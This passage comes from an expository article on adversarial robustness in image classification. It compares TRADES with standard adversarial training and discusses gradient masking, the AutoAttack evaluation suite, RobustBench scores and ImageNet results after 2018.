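TRADES scores 2.9 points lower than Mądry and colleagues' standard adversarial training under the weak attack and 3.9 points higher under the very strong one. Its score falls 2.5 points between the two attacks, compared with 9.4 for standard adversarial training, so TRADES masked gradients less in this experiment. Part of the lead of Qin and colleagues' own method may come from its smoother activation function.

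They could not get competitive results with TRADES on the full ImageNet at a budget of 4, though another team might have found better settings. TRADES had won on images of 64 × 64 pixels and 200 classes, but that did not make it easy to scale up.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The results of all these tests depend on how carefully someone ran the attack. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, was meant to remove much of that dependence by combining four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses only the model's output scores. AutoAttack applies the all-or-nothing rule of CAAD 2018 with white-box access, so a model gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

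RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defenses. It lists the original TRADES network for CIFAR-10 at 53.1% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), close to the 52.5% that Qin and colleagues found with their strongest attack. A CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, the method of JeromeR's third-placed defense, scores 66.4% under L2 changes of up to 0.5 on the same scale. The two scores aren't comparable because they use different distances. Neither network competed in the contest, but both results show that the methods gave real robustness on small images.

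TRADES training sometimes causes gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs produce networks with much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack. A team could therefore follow the published method and still get a misleading PGD score.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses, especially in defenses that use randomness or unusual designs. One randomized ensemble of CIFAR-10 classifiers was about 91% accurate under AutoAttack but about 18% accurate under an attack designed for that ensemble. A standard set of attacks, like a fixed set of contest attacks, is therefore a minimum test.

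### ImageNet robustness after the contests

By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues considered multi-step adversarial training the best defense against a fixed type of perturbation, with or without white-box access, and wrote that it had superseded their own method. The leading ImageNet models continued to use it. On RobustBench, a large adversarially trained Swin transformer reached 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2023, at an L∞ budget of 4. In 2024, adding a filtering step to the same network after training raised this to 62.1%, with clean accuracy of about 79%.

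These newer models are much more accurate than the networks of 2018, both on clean images and under attack. Their designs are larger and newer, and their training recipes have changed, so the gain since Qin and colleagues' 47% does not come from adversarial training alone. The budget is also only a quarter of the NIPS 2017 maximum and an eighth of the CAAD 2018 budget. Even at this limit, a white-box attacker could make the 2024 model misclassify more than a third of the test images.
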